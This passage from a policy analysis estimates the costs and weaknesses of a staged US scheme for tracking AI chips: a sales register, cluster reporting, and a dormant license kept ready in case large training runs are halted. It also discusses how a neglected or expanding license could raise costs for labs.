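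Whether the lower threshold is worth paying for depends on how people would evade a halt. Lowering it adds only 11,000 chips to the reports, at $4 to $41 per added chip, compared with 7 to 61 cents for each of the lab's chips. But Scher and Thiergart expect that once an agreement bans large training runs, cheaters will spread their work over many sites, perhaps with about 5,000 chips each. The high threshold already misses the cloud firm, which has twice that many. So although it finds nearly all the chips that developers use openly today, it might miss the ones that matter most during a halt.

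### A staged scheme

A government could start with a sales register, add cluster reporting above the high threshold, and draft a license without bringing it into force. To keep the draft ready, officials might spend 20 to 240 days a year updating it, and the lab might spend 40 to 200 hours rehearsing an application.

| Stage | Added cost per year | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Sales register | $35,000 to $247,000 | $35,000 to $247,000 |
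| Cluster reporting | $36,000 to $303,000 | $71,000 to $550,000 |
| License drafted but not in force | $25,000 to $271,000 | $95,000 to $821,000 |

The full scheme costs a little over half as much as the ownership register, and no chips sit idle. In a halt, officials would know where the lab's 500,000 chips are and how many others the chip maker had sold. They would also have a license ready to bring into force, if Congress had already passed the necessary law. They still wouldn't know who was renting the cloud firm's chips.

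The sales register should come first because it takes years to become complete. The holders replace a fifth of their chips each year, so after two years the register would cover only 40 percent of the chips in use. Cluster reporting can start later because the lab can list all its chips in its first report.

CCIA asked BIS to require cluster reports once or twice a year instead of quarterly, and to let companies simply confirm that a cluster they had already reported was still running. Both changes could reduce reporting costs. If filing twice a year halved the lab's hours, the lab would save up to $78,500 annually. But officials might then start a halt with six-month-old information, and the lab could have refitted a site in that time.

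Inspections wouldn't need a large new workforce. BIS completed 1,840 checks on exported goods in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. If 25 labs each had five sites, like the lab in the example, inspecting every site once a year would add 125 visits, or about 7 percent of that total.

### Would a dormant license decay or expand?

A neglected draft license could become useless if officials leave without training successors or if its forms refer to chips that nobody uses anymore. The AI Diffusion Rule caused similar confusion while it stayed in the regulations unenforced. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), BIS was still reminding exporters in May 2026 what its informal withdrawal of the rule meant.

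Even an active list can go out of date. Senator Warren, who opposes the administration's policy, wrote in a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee that BIS had added no companies to its Entity List since October 2025, after adding 465 entries in 2023. She cited reports that BIS chose not to list more than 100 companies, so staff losses may not be the main reason. A future administration could also choose to neglect a dormant license.

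Skipping the upkeep for five years would save at most $1.4 million in the example. If the government then brought the license into force, and confusion over outdated forms caused a one-week delay at a new site that officials meant to allow, the lab would lose about $15 million. The sales register and cluster reports would deteriorate more slowly, because companies would keep sending new information.

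Officials could also expand the scheme by lowering the threshold, asking more questions or bringing the license into force without a crisis. Convergence Analysis saw a chip register as groundwork for later rules, such as mandatory security features on chips, so some supporters see expansion as part of the appeal. Companies would have reason to count that possibility as a cost from the start.

If bringing the license into force idled one new site for a month, the lab would lose $67 million. Even a 1.2 percent chance of that in a given year adds about $800,000 to the expected cost, which doubles the high estimate for the whole staged scheme. At a 5 percent chance, the expected loss is $3.3 million a year, twice the high estimate for the ownership register.

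Congress could reduce this risk by fixing the threshold in law and requiring a vote before the license takes effect. It could also set an expiration date, but officials would have less reason to maintain the draft as that date approached. Requiring yearly rehearsals with published results would make neglect easier to spot, and the staged estimate already includes the lab's time for these rehearsals.
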